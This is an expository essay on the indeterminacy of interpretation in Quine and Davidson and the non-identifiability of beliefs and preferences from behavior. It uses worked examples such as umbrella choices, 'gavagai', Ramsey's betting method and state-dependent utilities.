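# Indeterminacy of Interpretation and the Non-Identifiability of Preferences from Behavior

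## What is it to explain behavior by beliefs and desires?

People ordinarily explain what someone does by saying what that person wants and believes. For example, a woman crossed the road because she wanted a newspaper and believed that the shop opposite sold them. Philosophers call a full account of this kind an interpretation. It explains an agent's behavior by assigning beliefs and desires to the agent and, if the agent speaks, meanings to the agent's words. Many different interpretations can explain the same behavior. The philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson argued that no fact settles which is correct, a thesis known as the indeterminacy of translation or of interpretation. Economists and computer scientists face a similar problem, called non-identifiability, when they try to infer people's preferences from recorded choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences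 of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that, for agents who make mistakes, behavior cannot be uniquely divided into what the agent wants and how the agent pursues it, even given a preference for simple explanations.

The question matters in practice when someone must use a record of a person's past behavior to act on her wishes or predict her choices in new circumstances. Economists do this when they estimate how households will respond to a change in pension rules. Engineers do it when they build a machine that learns a goal by watching a person pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that these engineers usually assume people choose the best action, perhaps with some random noise, although psychologists have found that people err in systematic ways.

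In Jonathan Bennett's *How to read minds in behavior* (1991), the basic form of explanation is that an animal "does what it thinks will produce what it wants". Neither the belief nor the want explains the behavior alone. A thirsty dog stays where it is if it does not know about the water, and a dog that knows about the water may stay because it is not thirsty. An observer can therefore infer what an animal wants from its behavior only by assuming what it believes, and vice versa.

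### Four people with umbrellas

A person is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Decision theorists describe her state of mind with two kinds of number, credences and utilities. Her credence in rain is her degree of belief that it will rain, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance is one in four (Chalmers 2025, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*). Her utilities measure how strongly she prefers some outcomes to others. Here *p* is her credence in rain, *d* is how much she dislikes getting wet, and *c* is how much she dislikes carrying the umbrella. The best outcome, staying dry with free hands, has a utility of 0.

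If she takes the umbrella, her utility is −*c* whatever the weather. If she leaves it, her utility is −*d* with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Her expected utility is the average of these utilities weighted by their probabilities, which is −*p* × *d*. She does best to take the umbrella when *p* × *d* exceeds *c*.

We can set *c* = 1 because utilities have no natural unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example with a 0.6 chance of rain and utilities of 10 for dry and unencumbered, 5 for dry with an umbrella and 0 for wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. Carrying the umbrella lowers utility by 5 and getting wet lowers it by 10, so dividing by 5 gives *c* = 1 and *d* = 2. The probability of rain times *d* is then 1.2, which is greater than *c*, so the walker takes the umbrella. If the utilities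 are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but rescaling gives *d* = 1.5 and a product of 0.9, so the walker leaves the umbrella. To predict the choice, we therefore need to know how much the walker would rather carry an umbrella than get wet.

Now take two neighbors who both leave home with umbrellas. Ruth thinks rain is likely (*p* = 0.8) and moderately dislikes getting wet (*d* = 2). Tom thinks rain is unlikely (*p* = 0.2) but hates getting wet (*d* = 8). The product is 1.6 for each of them, which exceeds 1, so both carry umbrellas. Watching them with heavier umbrellas does not reveal the difference, since both stop carrying them when the cost passes 1.6.

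Ruth and Tom would act differently if they both opened the door on a downpour, so that both credences went to 1. Ruth's product would then be 2 and Tom's 8, so if the only umbrella in the house were so bulky that carrying it had a disutility of 5, Tom would take it and Ruth would not. This test assumes that both believe what they see and that neither has changed in how much they mind getting wet. Bennett relies on the same two assumptions to explain why an interpreter cannot defend just any claim about wants by adding a convenient claim about beliefs. For example, an interpreter might say that an animal screams because it wants to eat an eagle and thinks the scream will make the eagle fall dead. Bennett argues that interpreters can rule this out because they can tie beliefs to the animal's surroundings, given some knowledge of what it can sense, and because basic desires stay fairly constant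 except when something visible changes them, such as a large meal.

Inge also carries an umbrella. She is certain it won't rain, but she likes carrying one, which is worth +1 to her. We can easily tell her apart from Ruth and Tom because she takes her umbrella out under a cloudless sky, when they leave theirs behind.

Paul, who wants to get wet and reasons badly, is a harder case. He has the same credence as Ruth, but his utilities have the opposite sign, so a soaking is worth +2 and the weight of the umbrella +1. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 1.6, and carrying it has 1. A sensible person with those tastes would leave it, but Paul has a fault that makes him choose the option with the lower expected utility, so he takes the umbrella.

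| | Credence in rain | Getting wet | Carrying | Expected utility of carrying | Expected utility of leaving | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.8 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1.6 | the higher |
| Tom | 0.2 | −8 | −1 | −1 | −1.6 | the higher |
| Inge | 0 | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | the higher |
| Paul | 0.8 | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1.6 | the lower |

Paul and Ruth will behave alike whatever the weather and however heavy the umbrella, because the two reversals always cancel. If the reversals extend to all his tastes, asking him does not help either. He would like to tell the truth, so he picks the worse option, lying, and says that he hates the rain. Bennett's two safeguards do not rule Paul out, since his beliefs follow the weather exactly as Ruth's do and his desires never change. The safeguards limit how far a change in the beliefs we attribute to someone can be offset by a change in the desires, but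 Paul's oddity is in how he acts on his beliefs and desires.

### Policy, reward and planner

Computer scientists represent this third ingredient separately. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation, including situations that never come up. Ruth's policy covers what she would do in next Tuesday's drizzle and with the monster umbrella she has never owned. A reward function represents what the agent wants by giving a numerical score to each action in each situation. A planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents how the agent gets from wants to actions, and in the words of Armstrong and Mindermann it "encodes all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human". A planner and a reward function that together yield a certain policy are called a planner-reward pair, or a decomposition of that policy.

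The scheme treats beliefs as part of the planner rather than as a separate component, since Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs, along with forgetfulness and limited planning, among the ways human behavior departs from the ideal. Ruth's reward function represents her dislikes, and her planner assigns rain a probability of 0.8 on such mornings and chooses the better option. Paul's reward function is the opposite of hers, and his planner chooses the worse option. The two planner-reward pairs yield the same policy.

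Wants, beliefs and reasoning together produce behavior, and an observer sees only the behavior. The observer is like someone who is told that two whole numbers multiply to 12, and who can rule out 5 but cannot tell whether the numbers are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6. Assuming one number would determine the other, and people constantly make similar assumptions about behavior without noticing. When they see a man with an umbrella, they assume that he reasons normally and has seen the same clouds they have, so it seems obvious that he dislikes rain.

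Such assumptions can lead researchers to confident mistakes. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski 2004) gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another, who can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Players often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence of a widespread taste for fairness. Manski imagines some players who care only about their own winnings and others who maximize the product of the two players' winnings, which is a strong form of fairness. He combines each motive with three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the size of the offer. With $10 to divide, the selfish players offer $2.50, $5 and $5 under the three beliefs, and the fair-minded ones offer $5, $5 and about $6.67. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish.

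His other example is schooling. Economists who study why young people go to college have to assume something about what students expect to earn afterwards, and different studies have made quite different assumptions. Manski showed that if students ignore their own ability when they estimate those earnings, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they do not care about earnings at all. The researcher's mistake about the students' beliefs then leads to a mistake about their desires. Manski proposes asking people directly for their expectations, as percentages, and using the answers alongside their choices.

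Beliefs and desires may not be the right categories for explaining behavior. Chalmers thinks it hard to understand human action without something like them, but he also reports Patricia and Paul Churchland's complaint that they are crude terms inherited from everyday psychology. More refined categories would not remove the indeterminacy, because when several hidden factors together explain an action, a change in one can offset a change in another.

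### Three ways for a question to stay open

An observer who cannot tell Ruth from Tom, or Ruth from Paul, might be in any of three situations, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

Underdetermination, the mildest, occurs when the available evidence does not settle which of several accounts is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example. If I know only that you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, I know that you did not buy six oranges. If you bought some of each, four baskets remain possible, from one orange and eight apples to four oranges and two apples. Looking in the bag would settle which one you bought. Underdetermination can be transient like this, lasting until better evidence arrives, or permanent, so that even all possible evidence would not decide between the accounts.

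Non-identifiability is more specific. It means that different values of an unknown quantity predict exactly the same data, so no amount of that data can separate them. If a traveler steps on a scale holding her suitcase and it reads 80 kilos, repeating the measurement won't tell her how much the suitcase weighs. She also has to weigh herself without it. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) defines a set of parameters as identified if different values would, under the model, lead to different distributions of the observable data. The paper discusses a model of lifetime saving whose unknowns include people's patience and their beliefs about future Social Security payments. A household that saves little may be impatient, or it may expect a generous pension. Survey answers about expected payments help separate these explanations, and without them the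 researcher has to rely on stronger assumptions.

Indeterminacy is the claim that no fact, known or unknown, settles which of several accounts is true. It is a claim about the world, not about anyone's evidence. For example, no fact settles which end of a plain length of rope is the beginning. This is unsurprising for a rope, but it is startling to say the same about what a person means or wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* states Quine's claim in this strong form, that there is no determinate meaning to discover, rather than that meanings are hard to discover.

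Indeterminacy implies non-identifiability, since data cannot identify a fact that does not exist. The reverse does not hold, because the suitcase has a weight whether or not anyone puts it down. Inferring that neither of two interpretations is the correct one because no behavior could separate them requires a further premise, roughly that behavior is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

Decision theorists agree about the mathematics but disagree about this premise. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) describes a wife who is choosing insurance. Several combinations of beliefs and utilities predict the same insurance choices, so a researcher can use any of them to forecast those choices. But if the researcher wants to know whether she will book a vacation for next summer, her actual belief matters, and a combination chosen for convenience may be the wrong one. On this view, there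 is a fact about what she believes, but her insurance choices don't reveal it. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) recalls an older view in the field that one should not talk about actual beliefs at all, because we can observe only a person's preferences among options.

The case of Ruth and Paul illustrates the disagreement. Suppose they would behave the same way in every possible situation. Most people will still feel that Paul is different because he has inside him a real longing for rain and a real defect that frustrates it. Someone who holds the older view must reply that "Ruth" and "Paul" are two descriptions of the same sort of person.

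Two questions are central to this subject. The first is how far behavior narrows the field of interpretations, and the second is whether anything else can narrow it further. Behavior clearly rules out some interpretations, since Inge's behavior under a blue sky exposes her and a downpour separates Ruth from Tom. How much it can rule out depends on how many situations the observer may draw on, and above all on whether the observer may assume that the agent reasons well. Bennett gives an example of what else might narrow the field. One theorist credits an animal with the concepts of one, two and three. Another adds the concept of four, plus a mental block that keeps the animal from using it except to compare groups of four with other groups. Both predict the same behavior. Bennett prefers the first account because it is simpler, but he would change his mind if the best theory of how the animal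 gets from one belief to another implied that it had the concept of four.

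## Why did Quine and Davidson think interpretation is indeterminate?

Quine approached the problem through translation. He argued that two people could translate the same language in conflicting ways, that both translations could fit everything its speakers say or would say, and that neither would be the right one. He was arguing against the idea that a sentence expresses one definite thing, a proposition, which its correct translations also express. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* quotes his later remark that the argument shows this idea to be "untenable". He also rejected the common view that a word's meaning is an item in the speaker's mind, and that translating the word means finding the foreign word attached to the same item. Understanding Society's *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes his description of this view as the myth of a museum in which "the exhibits are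 meanings and the words are ...".

### The linguist's evidence

Quine imagines a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider has ever learned and that has no known relatives. She has no interpreter and can observe only speakers' behavior and surroundings. Quine calls her task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

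The linguist can't learn enough just by listening to what people say unprompted. Suppose three of their sentences mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit will say only one of them at a time, so she won't learn from such remarks that "Animal" applies wherever "Rabbit" does. She has to ask people about each sentence in different circumstances and see whether they agree, and for that she needs to tell yes from no. Gestures are a poor guide because they differ between peoples. If she has often heard "evet" and "yok" in answer to her questions but doesn't know which is which, Quine suggests that she repeat people's own remarks back to them. The answer she usually gets is probably yes. This test works only if people mostly agree with their own remarks, so she is already assuming that they are fairly reasonable.

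Once the linguist can recognize agreement, she can find out what prompts it. For a given speaker at a given time, Quine defines the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence as the set of all stimulations that would prompt him to assent to it. A stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period, together with whatever reaches the other senses. It prompts assent if the speaker would say no before receiving it and yes afterwards. The change of answer matters because a man who knows his friend is away tracking a giraffe will say so all day, whatever is in front of him. The negative stimulus meaning is the corresponding set for dissent, and the two sets together make up the stimulus meaning. Quine defines these sets in terms of stimulations instead of objects such as rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would also prompt assent.

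The definition covers what the speaker would say in situations that never arise, much as a policy covers what an agent would do in them. Quine therefore gives the linguist far more evidence than anyone could collect, and asks what that evidence would still leave undecided.

What speakers assent to and dissent from settles a good deal for Quine's linguist. She can match "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" as whole sentences, and Quine accepts that this match is either right or wrong. She can also find the word for "not", because adding it to a short sentence turns assent into dissent. She should therefore never report that the speakers accept an outright contradiction. If her dictionary makes them say "it is raining and it is not raining", the dictionary is probably wrong. This is Quine's version of the principle of charity, and he extends it to beliefs that are merely very strange.

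### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

The linguist goes beyond this evidence when she divides the sentences into words and pairs those words with English ones. She might decide that "gavagai" refers to rabbits, but it could instead refer to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is in view, some of its parts and one of its stages are too, so all three translations predict the same answers. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage.

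Quine argued that the linguist can't settle what "gavagai" refers to just by asking. Suppose she points to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and says, "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?" An ear is not a foot, so a yes seems to show that the word refers to the whole animal. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she must first have translated the phrase for "is the same as", and a rival translator can translate it differently.

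| "Gavagai" | "Is the same as" | What the speaker agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit | is the same as | This rabbit is that rabbit |
| undetached rabbit part | is part of the same rabbit as | This part and that part belong to one rabbit |
| rabbit stage | is a stage of the same rabbit as | This stage and that stage belong to one rabbit |

The speaker says yes in every row. Asking the speaker to count doesn't settle the translation either, because a translator who takes "gavagai" to mean "rabbit part" can take "How many gavagais?" to ask how many rabbits the parts belong to. An odd translation of one word can always be offset by an odd translation of another, just as Tom's low credence in rain was offset by his hatred of getting wet.

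Gareth Evans, in 1975, and later Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the objection that further questions would expose the odd translations. An argument of this kind might use a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" means "rabbit part" and another of the speaker's words means "white", he should agree that there is a white gavagai present, because the foot is one. But he agrees only when the whole rabbit is white. A translator who keeps "rabbit part" now has to say that the second word means "white" when people talk about huts and clouds, but "part of a white animal" when it comes next to "gavagai". After enough of these repairs, it begins to look as though the people are just talking about rabbits.

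Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine by arguing that some alternative translation will survive any such test, however complicated or unnatural it becomes. Quine allowed a dictionary to translate a word differently in different contexts. He also recognized that linguists prefer to give short words simple meanings, but he considered this a sensible working rule, not a law about how people speak. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the odd dictionary's awkwardness is evidence that it is wrong, and less about whether such a dictionary could be written.

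Quine also had a way of producing rivals that needs no such repairs. A proxy function pairs each object with another object, its proxy, and never gives two objects the same proxy. For example, it might pair each thing with the rest of the universe. We then reinterpret every word to fit. The name "Tabitha" used to refer to a certain cat, and now refers to the whole universe minus that cat. The phrase "is a cat" used to be true of cats, and is now true of anything that consists of the whole universe minus a cat. "Tabitha is a cat" is true under the new scheme exactly when it was true under the old one, and the same goes for every other sentence. People will also go on saying these sentences in the same circumstances.

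Different objects must have different proxies. If a cat and a dog had the same proxy, "is a cat" would have to be both true and false of it. Because the proxies differ, "is the same as" and the number words can keep their usual translations. "White" gets one new meaning, the same for huts and rabbits. The questions that raised problems for the translator who favored rabbit parts therefore don't raise problems for this translation.

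Proxy functions show that the truth of sentences, together with the circumstances in which people accept them, does not determine what words refer to. Whether reference is indeterminate therefore depends on whether anything else could determine it. David Lewis, for example, thought that some things are by nature better candidates than others for a word to refer to.

### The argument from whole theories

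Reinterpreting "Tabitha" never changes a sentence from true to false, so a skeptic could doubt that any of this matters. Quine had a second argument, which he thought went deeper, that translators could also disagree about whole sentences, so that one translates a remark as something true and the other as something false.

The argument starts from Quine's claim that observations never test a scientific statement on its own. If an experiment doesn't come out as a physicist predicted, she can give up her hypothesis, or keep it and blame the instruments or some background assumption. Different overall theories can therefore fit the same observations, and Quine thought this would remain true even if we had every possible observation.

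Suppose two translators who both believe theory A are working on a foreign people's physics. Another theory, B, differs from A about things like neutrinos but agrees with it on everything observable. The translators agree on how to match all the foreign observation sentences with English ones. The first then reads the rest of the foreign physics as A, and the second reads it as B. The second thinks B is peculiar, but people can believe peculiar theories. Nothing the foreign physicists would say in response to any stimulation counts against either reading.

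So far this shows only that the evidence is indecisive. Quine adds a principle about facts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his physicalism. Either the physical facts settle the facts about a subject, or there are no facts about that subject. For instance, the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas settles its temperature, so there are facts about temperature. For meaning, Quine thought the relevant physical facts were facts about how people are disposed to behave. Those facts fit both translations, so he concluded that there is no fact about which one is correct.

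Noam Chomsky objected that this is only ordinary underdetermination. Every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and we don't conclude that there are no facts about trees and tables, so he saw no reason to treat translation differently. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point. For a physicist who accepts theory A, the theory settles what neutrinos are like. The two translators both accept A, so they agree about all of physics, but they can still disagree about what the foreigners mean. Quine concluded that translation remains open even given "the whole truth about nature".

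This reply assumes that the truth about nature doesn't include truths about meaning. A linguist might say that meanings belong in her theory, as neutrinos belong in a physicist's, because they help explain what we observe. Yoes makes this complaint and notes the irony that Quine, who did so much to discredit reducing scientific statements to observations, seems to demand that statements about meaning be reduced to behavior. Critics add that if we assume there is nothing to meaning beyond behavior, it is hardly surprising that we find no determinate meanings.

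Quine considered whether the brain of someone who speaks both languages might supply further facts, since her nervous system might pair each foreign sentence with an English one. He was willing to grant that it does, but pointed out that another bilingual might have different pairings and still speak both languages in exactly the same way, except when translating. Neither set of pairings would then be the correct one for the two languages. Quine's critics can accept that and still hold that each bilingual's brain settles what she herself means.

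The second argument also has a gap that the proxy-function argument doesn't. Quine admitted that he couldn't give an example of two complete rival translations, because making the second would mean translating the whole language again. He relied on the idea that the sentences we can check directly are too few to determine all the others. Dolan (1967) objected that part of the evidence can underdetermine a theory even when all of it together does not. Robert Kirk later argued that Quine's step from rival theories to rival translations works only if we already assume that matching the observation sentences is all that correct translation requires. With that assumption, the argument doesn't need the point about scientific theories.

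Other critics rejected the conclusion because it also applies to us. Quine accepted that a perverse and ingenious person could reinterpret a neighbor's English, attributing bizarre opinions to the neighbor and still fitting everything the neighbor would ever say. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock objected that people would then have no definite idea of what they themselves mean, although they seem to know this better than anyone. Quine did not think indeterminacy makes translation impossible in practice. We have good practical reasons to prefer "rabbit" to "undetached rabbit part", and conversation goes more smoothly when we do.

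### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson, Quine's student, kept the imaginary linguist but gave her a different goal. A person can know that the German "Es regnet" translates the French "Il pleut" without understanding either sentence. Davidson wanted a theory that would let someone understand the speakers, so his linguist describes the conditions under which their sentences are true. For example, "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. He called her task radical interpretation. A language has infinitely many sentences, so the theory must derive these conditions from a finite list of words and a finite set of rules, as the logician Alfred Tarski had done for the artificial languages of logic.

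Truth conditions are a less crude guide to meaning than they may seem, because a theory has to get them right for many sentences at once. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is correct that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. But a theory that implied this would have to connect "Schnee" with grass, and it would go wrong as soon as someone pointed at snow and said "Das ist Schnee".

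The interpreter's evidence is which sentences people hold true and in what circumstances. Davidson assumes that she can recognize when someone holds a sentence true before she knows what it means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes holding a sentence true as a "vector of two forces", what the speaker's words mean and what he believes. If a man holds "Es regnet" true, the sentence may mean that it is raining, and he may believe that it is. It may also mean that it is snowing, and he may wrongly believe that. The interpreter observes only the combined effect of meaning and belief, without knowing either one.

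According to Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson took his solution from decision theory, where Frank Ramsey had separated credences from utilities by holding one fixed while he worked out the other. Davidson's interpreter holds belief fixed. She notices that the speaker accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it is dry. She assumes that he believes what she would believe in his place, that it is raining, and can then infer that this is what the sentence means. As she learns more of his words, she can use them to discover more of his beliefs, which may lead her to revise her account of the words.

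She won't always assume that he is right. Suppose he says "Es regnet" one sunny morning while a neighbor's sprinkler is hitting his window. It makes more sense for her to suppose that he has mistaken the sprinkler for rain, as she might have done herself, than to decide that the sentence also applies to sprinklers. Ellis emphasizes that, for Davidson, the concept of belief is useful because it explains such differences between what people hold true and what is true.

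Davidson's principle of charity has two parts. The first is that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent and that he reasons more or less logically. The second is that his most basic beliefs are mostly true and are about the things around him that cause them. Quine used charity largely to test whether a translation had gone wrong, whereas Davidson thought that a creature whose sounds and movements showed no such pattern would have no beliefs at all. He also thought that two people can disagree about something only if they agree about a great deal else. Whether charity is really a requirement for having beliefs or a value judgment by the interpreter is a separate question.

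Ellis doubts that the imaginary interpreter can support Davidson's conclusion about the mind. The interpreter's methods show what someone would have to assume to work out another person's beliefs from scratch. They show what beliefs are only if an interpreter can always discover them, and Ellis finds no independent argument for this in Davidson's work. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states, whether or not anyone could detect them, can accept everything Davidson says about the method and still reject his conclusion. This objection is close to the complaint about Quine's behaviorism, although Davidson himself rejected behaviorism.

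### Rome and the emeralds

Charity rules out many interpretations, but Davidson thought that more than one would always remain. His first example applies a proxy function to a map. On the ordinary interpretation of English, "Rome" refers to Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of cities in Italy. On the alternative, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy.

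"Rome is a city in Italy" is true on both interpretations, and "Paris is a city in Italy" is false on both, since the area 100 miles south of Paris is not 100 miles south of any Italian city. An interpreter who shifted "Rome" but not the rest of the sentence would take people to be claiming that a patch of the Tyrrhenian Sea is an Italian city. But if she uses either scheme consistently, nothing that anyone says will count against it.

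The second example concerns a woman who often uses "blue" for things that most people call green, such as emeralds. She points at one and says, "That emerald is blue." The interpreter can assume that she sees the color correctly and uses "blue" to mean green, which makes her statement true. Alternatively, the interpreter can assume that she means the same by "blue" as everyone else does and has a false belief about the stone, which makes her statement false. Both accounts explain why she holds the sentence true, but they attribute different meanings and beliefs to her.

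An interpreter who thinks the woman uses "blue" in an odd way should check what she says about grass and limes. One who thinks she is mistaken about emeralds should have some idea of how she came to be mistaken. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should make the speaker as intelligible as possible. This doesn't always favor the first account, even though that account makes the woman's beliefs true, because a false belief sometimes makes more sense than an odd use of a word. Davidson held that nothing in the world decides between the two accounts, provided that the interpreter carries her choice through consistently when she interprets the woman's other words and beliefs.

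In the first example, moving Rome 100 miles leaves every sentence true or false as before, but in the second, the interpreters disagree about whether the woman has said something true.

### Two scales for one temperature

Quine inferred from indeterminacy that there are no facts about what people mean. Davidson didn't, and he explained why by comparing interpretation with measurement. A day can be 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Both numbers are correct, and having two scales doesn't make temperature unreal. Davidson thought that several interpretations can likewise describe the same pattern in a person's speech and behavior. He identified meaning with whatever the successful interpretations have in common.

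Commentators describe this view differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on indeterminacy presents it as a purely epistemological problem. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* denies that indeterminacy merely reflects a limit on what interpreters can find out, and Ellis agrees that each of the rival theories captures everything relevant. The comparison with temperature supports the second reading, because someone who knows that it is 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit is not missing a further fact about which is the real temperature.

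The comparison works because the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales agree on everything we use temperatures for. We can convert any Celsius reading to Fahrenheit by multiplying it by 1.8 and adding 32. If noon was warmer than dawn on one scale, it was also warmer on the other. The scales also agree on the ratio between two differences in temperature. A rise from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the same rises are 36 and 18 degrees. But 20 is twice 10, while the equivalent Fahrenheit readings are 68 and 50, so "today is twice as hot as yesterday" can be true on one scale and false on the other, which means it doesn't describe a fact about the weather itself.

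Indeterminacy is harmless in the same way only if the rival interpretations agree on everything that matters and whatever they disagree about is like "twice as hot". The Rome example easily meets this condition, because a simple rule converts one scheme into the other and a traveler could reach Rome using either. Calling the emerald example harmless requires a stronger claim, that whether the woman is mistaken about emeralds depends on the interpreter's scheme, just as whether today is twice as hot depends on the scale. From her remark, we can conclude only that either her beliefs or her use of words differs from ours.

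The condition is hardest to meet when interpreters disagree about what someone wants. Ruth and Paul take their umbrellas on the same days, but Ruth wants to stay dry and Paul wants to get wet. A friend trying to give them what they want would bring Ruth indoors and leave Paul out in the rain. The two interpretations therefore call for opposite treatment of people who behave identically, so they cannot be different ways of stating the same facts, as Fahrenheit and Celsius temperatures are. Davidson could answer that charity rules out the interpretation on which Paul always chooses what he likes less, because someone so consistently unreasonable would not have intelligible desires. His claim that indeterminacy is harmless therefore depends on charity ruling out every interpretation that gets a person's wants seriously wrong.

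## If an agent is perfectly rational, do its choices reveal what it believes and wants?

An interpreter could go further than Davidson and assume that the agent always takes the option with the highest expected utility. This assumption rules out Paul, but not Ruth or Tom, who both reason perfectly. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher whose approach Davidson borrowed, nevertheless thought that the right set of choices could reveal both a person's credences and her utilities.

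### Ramsey's method

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Ramsey separated a person's credences from their utilities by looking for a single credence that he could establish before he knew how much the person valued anything.

Ramsey started with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, which he called ethically neutral. For most people, whether a stranger's coin landed heads yesterday is ethically neutral. Suppose Mara would rather have $10 than nothing. We offer her a choice between $10 if the coin landed heads and $10 if it landed tails. If she thought heads more likely, she would choose the first. If she doesn't mind which she gets, her credence in heads is one half, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* explains. We need to know that she prefers $10 to nothing, but not by how much.

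We can now use the coin to measure her utilities, because her utility for an even chance of two prizes is the average of her utilities for each. We give "nothing" a utility of 0 and $10 a utility of 1, which is a choice of scale, and then look for gambles that she finds equally good.

| Mara is indifferent between | and | so the new prize has a utility of |
|---|---|---|
| $25 on heads, nothing on tails | $10 for certain | $25: 2 |
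| $40 on heads, nothing on tails | $25 on heads, $10 on tails | $40: 3 |
| $60 on heads, nothing on tails | $25 for certain | $60: 4 |
| $150 on heads, nothing on tails | $60 for certain | $150: 8 |
| $200 on heads, nothing on tails | $150 on heads, $25 on tails | $200: 10 |

Finally, we offer Mara a bet on something other than the coin, such as whether tomorrow's 8:15 train will be late. She is indifferent between $40 for certain and a ticket that pays $200 if the train is late and nothing otherwise. If *p* is her credence that it will be late, the ticket's expected utility is 10*p* and the utility of $40 is 3, so *p* is 0.3. An observer who had skipped the coin step and treated dollars as utilities would have divided 40 by 200 and got 0.2.

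In principle, we could find her credence in anything else in the same way. Ramsey also listed conditions on a person's preferences, such as that they are never circular, which are meant to ensure that the measurements are consistent. A representation theorem proves that preferences meeting such conditions fit some set of credences and utilities. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's theorem somewhat incomplete and offers a new one that doesn't use neutral propositions. The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954.

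### The same prize in different weather

Ramsey's method requires Mara to choose among gambles that nobody will ever offer her, and to believe that the prizes will arrive. Ramsey imagined an experimenter with "the power of the Almighty" who could convince the subject of this. The method also requires that Mara not care how the coin lands, apart from the gamble itself. If she had already bet a friend $50 on tails, an extra $10 would be worth more to her on heads, when she has just lost. Being indifferent between winning it on heads and on tails would then no longer show that she thinks the two equally likely.

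The most troublesome assumption is that a prize is worth the same to Mara whatever happens. Suppose that if the train is late, she will miss a job interview and be too miserable to enjoy $200. She might then be indifferent between the $40 and the ticket even though she thinks the train will probably be late. In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann described a similar case in a letter to Savage. A man's wife is about to have an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He would rather bet $100 on her survival than on the toss of a fair coin, because the money will be no use to him if she dies. Ramsey's method would wrongly imply that he thinks she is more likely to survive than not.

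Economists call a utility that varies in this way state-dependent. If we allow such utilities, we can replace a person's credences *P* with almost any other credences *Q* without changing any expected utility. In each state of the world, we multiply the utility of every outcome by *P*/*Q*. *Q* then cancels when we multiply the new credence by the new utility, so the product is the same as before. The only restriction is that *Q* cannot be zero where *P* isn't.

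For example, Nina and Omar are deciding between a museum and a picnic. Nina's credence in rain is 0.5 and Omar's is 0.8. Omar's utilities are Nina's multiplied by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if it rains and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if it stays dry.

| | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Museum in the rain | 8 | 5 |
| Museum in dry weather | 8 | 20 |
| Picnic in the rain | 2 | 1.25 |
| Picnic in dry weather | 10 | 25 |
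| Expected utility of the museum | 8 | 8 |
| Expected utility of the picnic | 6 | 6 |

They both choose the museum, and they would agree about any other option as well. Omar has no preference between a museum ticket valid only in the rain and one valid only in dry weather, since 0.8 × 5 and 0.2 × 20 are both 4. Ramsey's method therefore gives him a credence of 0.5 in rain, the same as Nina.

A downpour led Ruth and Tom to choose differently, but no new evidence will do the same to Nina and Omar. Suppose both see a forecast that is twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Nina's credence in rain rises to 2/3 and Omar's to 8/9. For Nina, the museum is now worth 8 and the picnic about 4.7, while for Omar they are worth about 6.7 and 3.9. His figures are both five-sixths of hers, so they still choose alike. Ruth and Tom differed because each minded carrying an umbrella equally in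 all weathers, whereas Omar's tastes vary with the weather by exactly enough to offset the difference between his beliefs and Nina's.

The difference would show if they could choose the weather. Nina enjoys the museum equally in rain and sunshine, but Omar would pay a lot to visit on a dry day. Nobody can choose the weather, but people can influence other things, such as their health, and the economist Jacques Drèze built a theory of how to measure credences in such cases. We could also ask Nina and Omar how likely they think rain is, as Manski recommends. Economists have often distrusted such answers because, unlike choices, they have little consequence for the person giving them. But Manski found that most survey respondents are willing to give percentages and that their answers make sense. Once Omar has told us "80 percent", we can work out his utilities from his choices.

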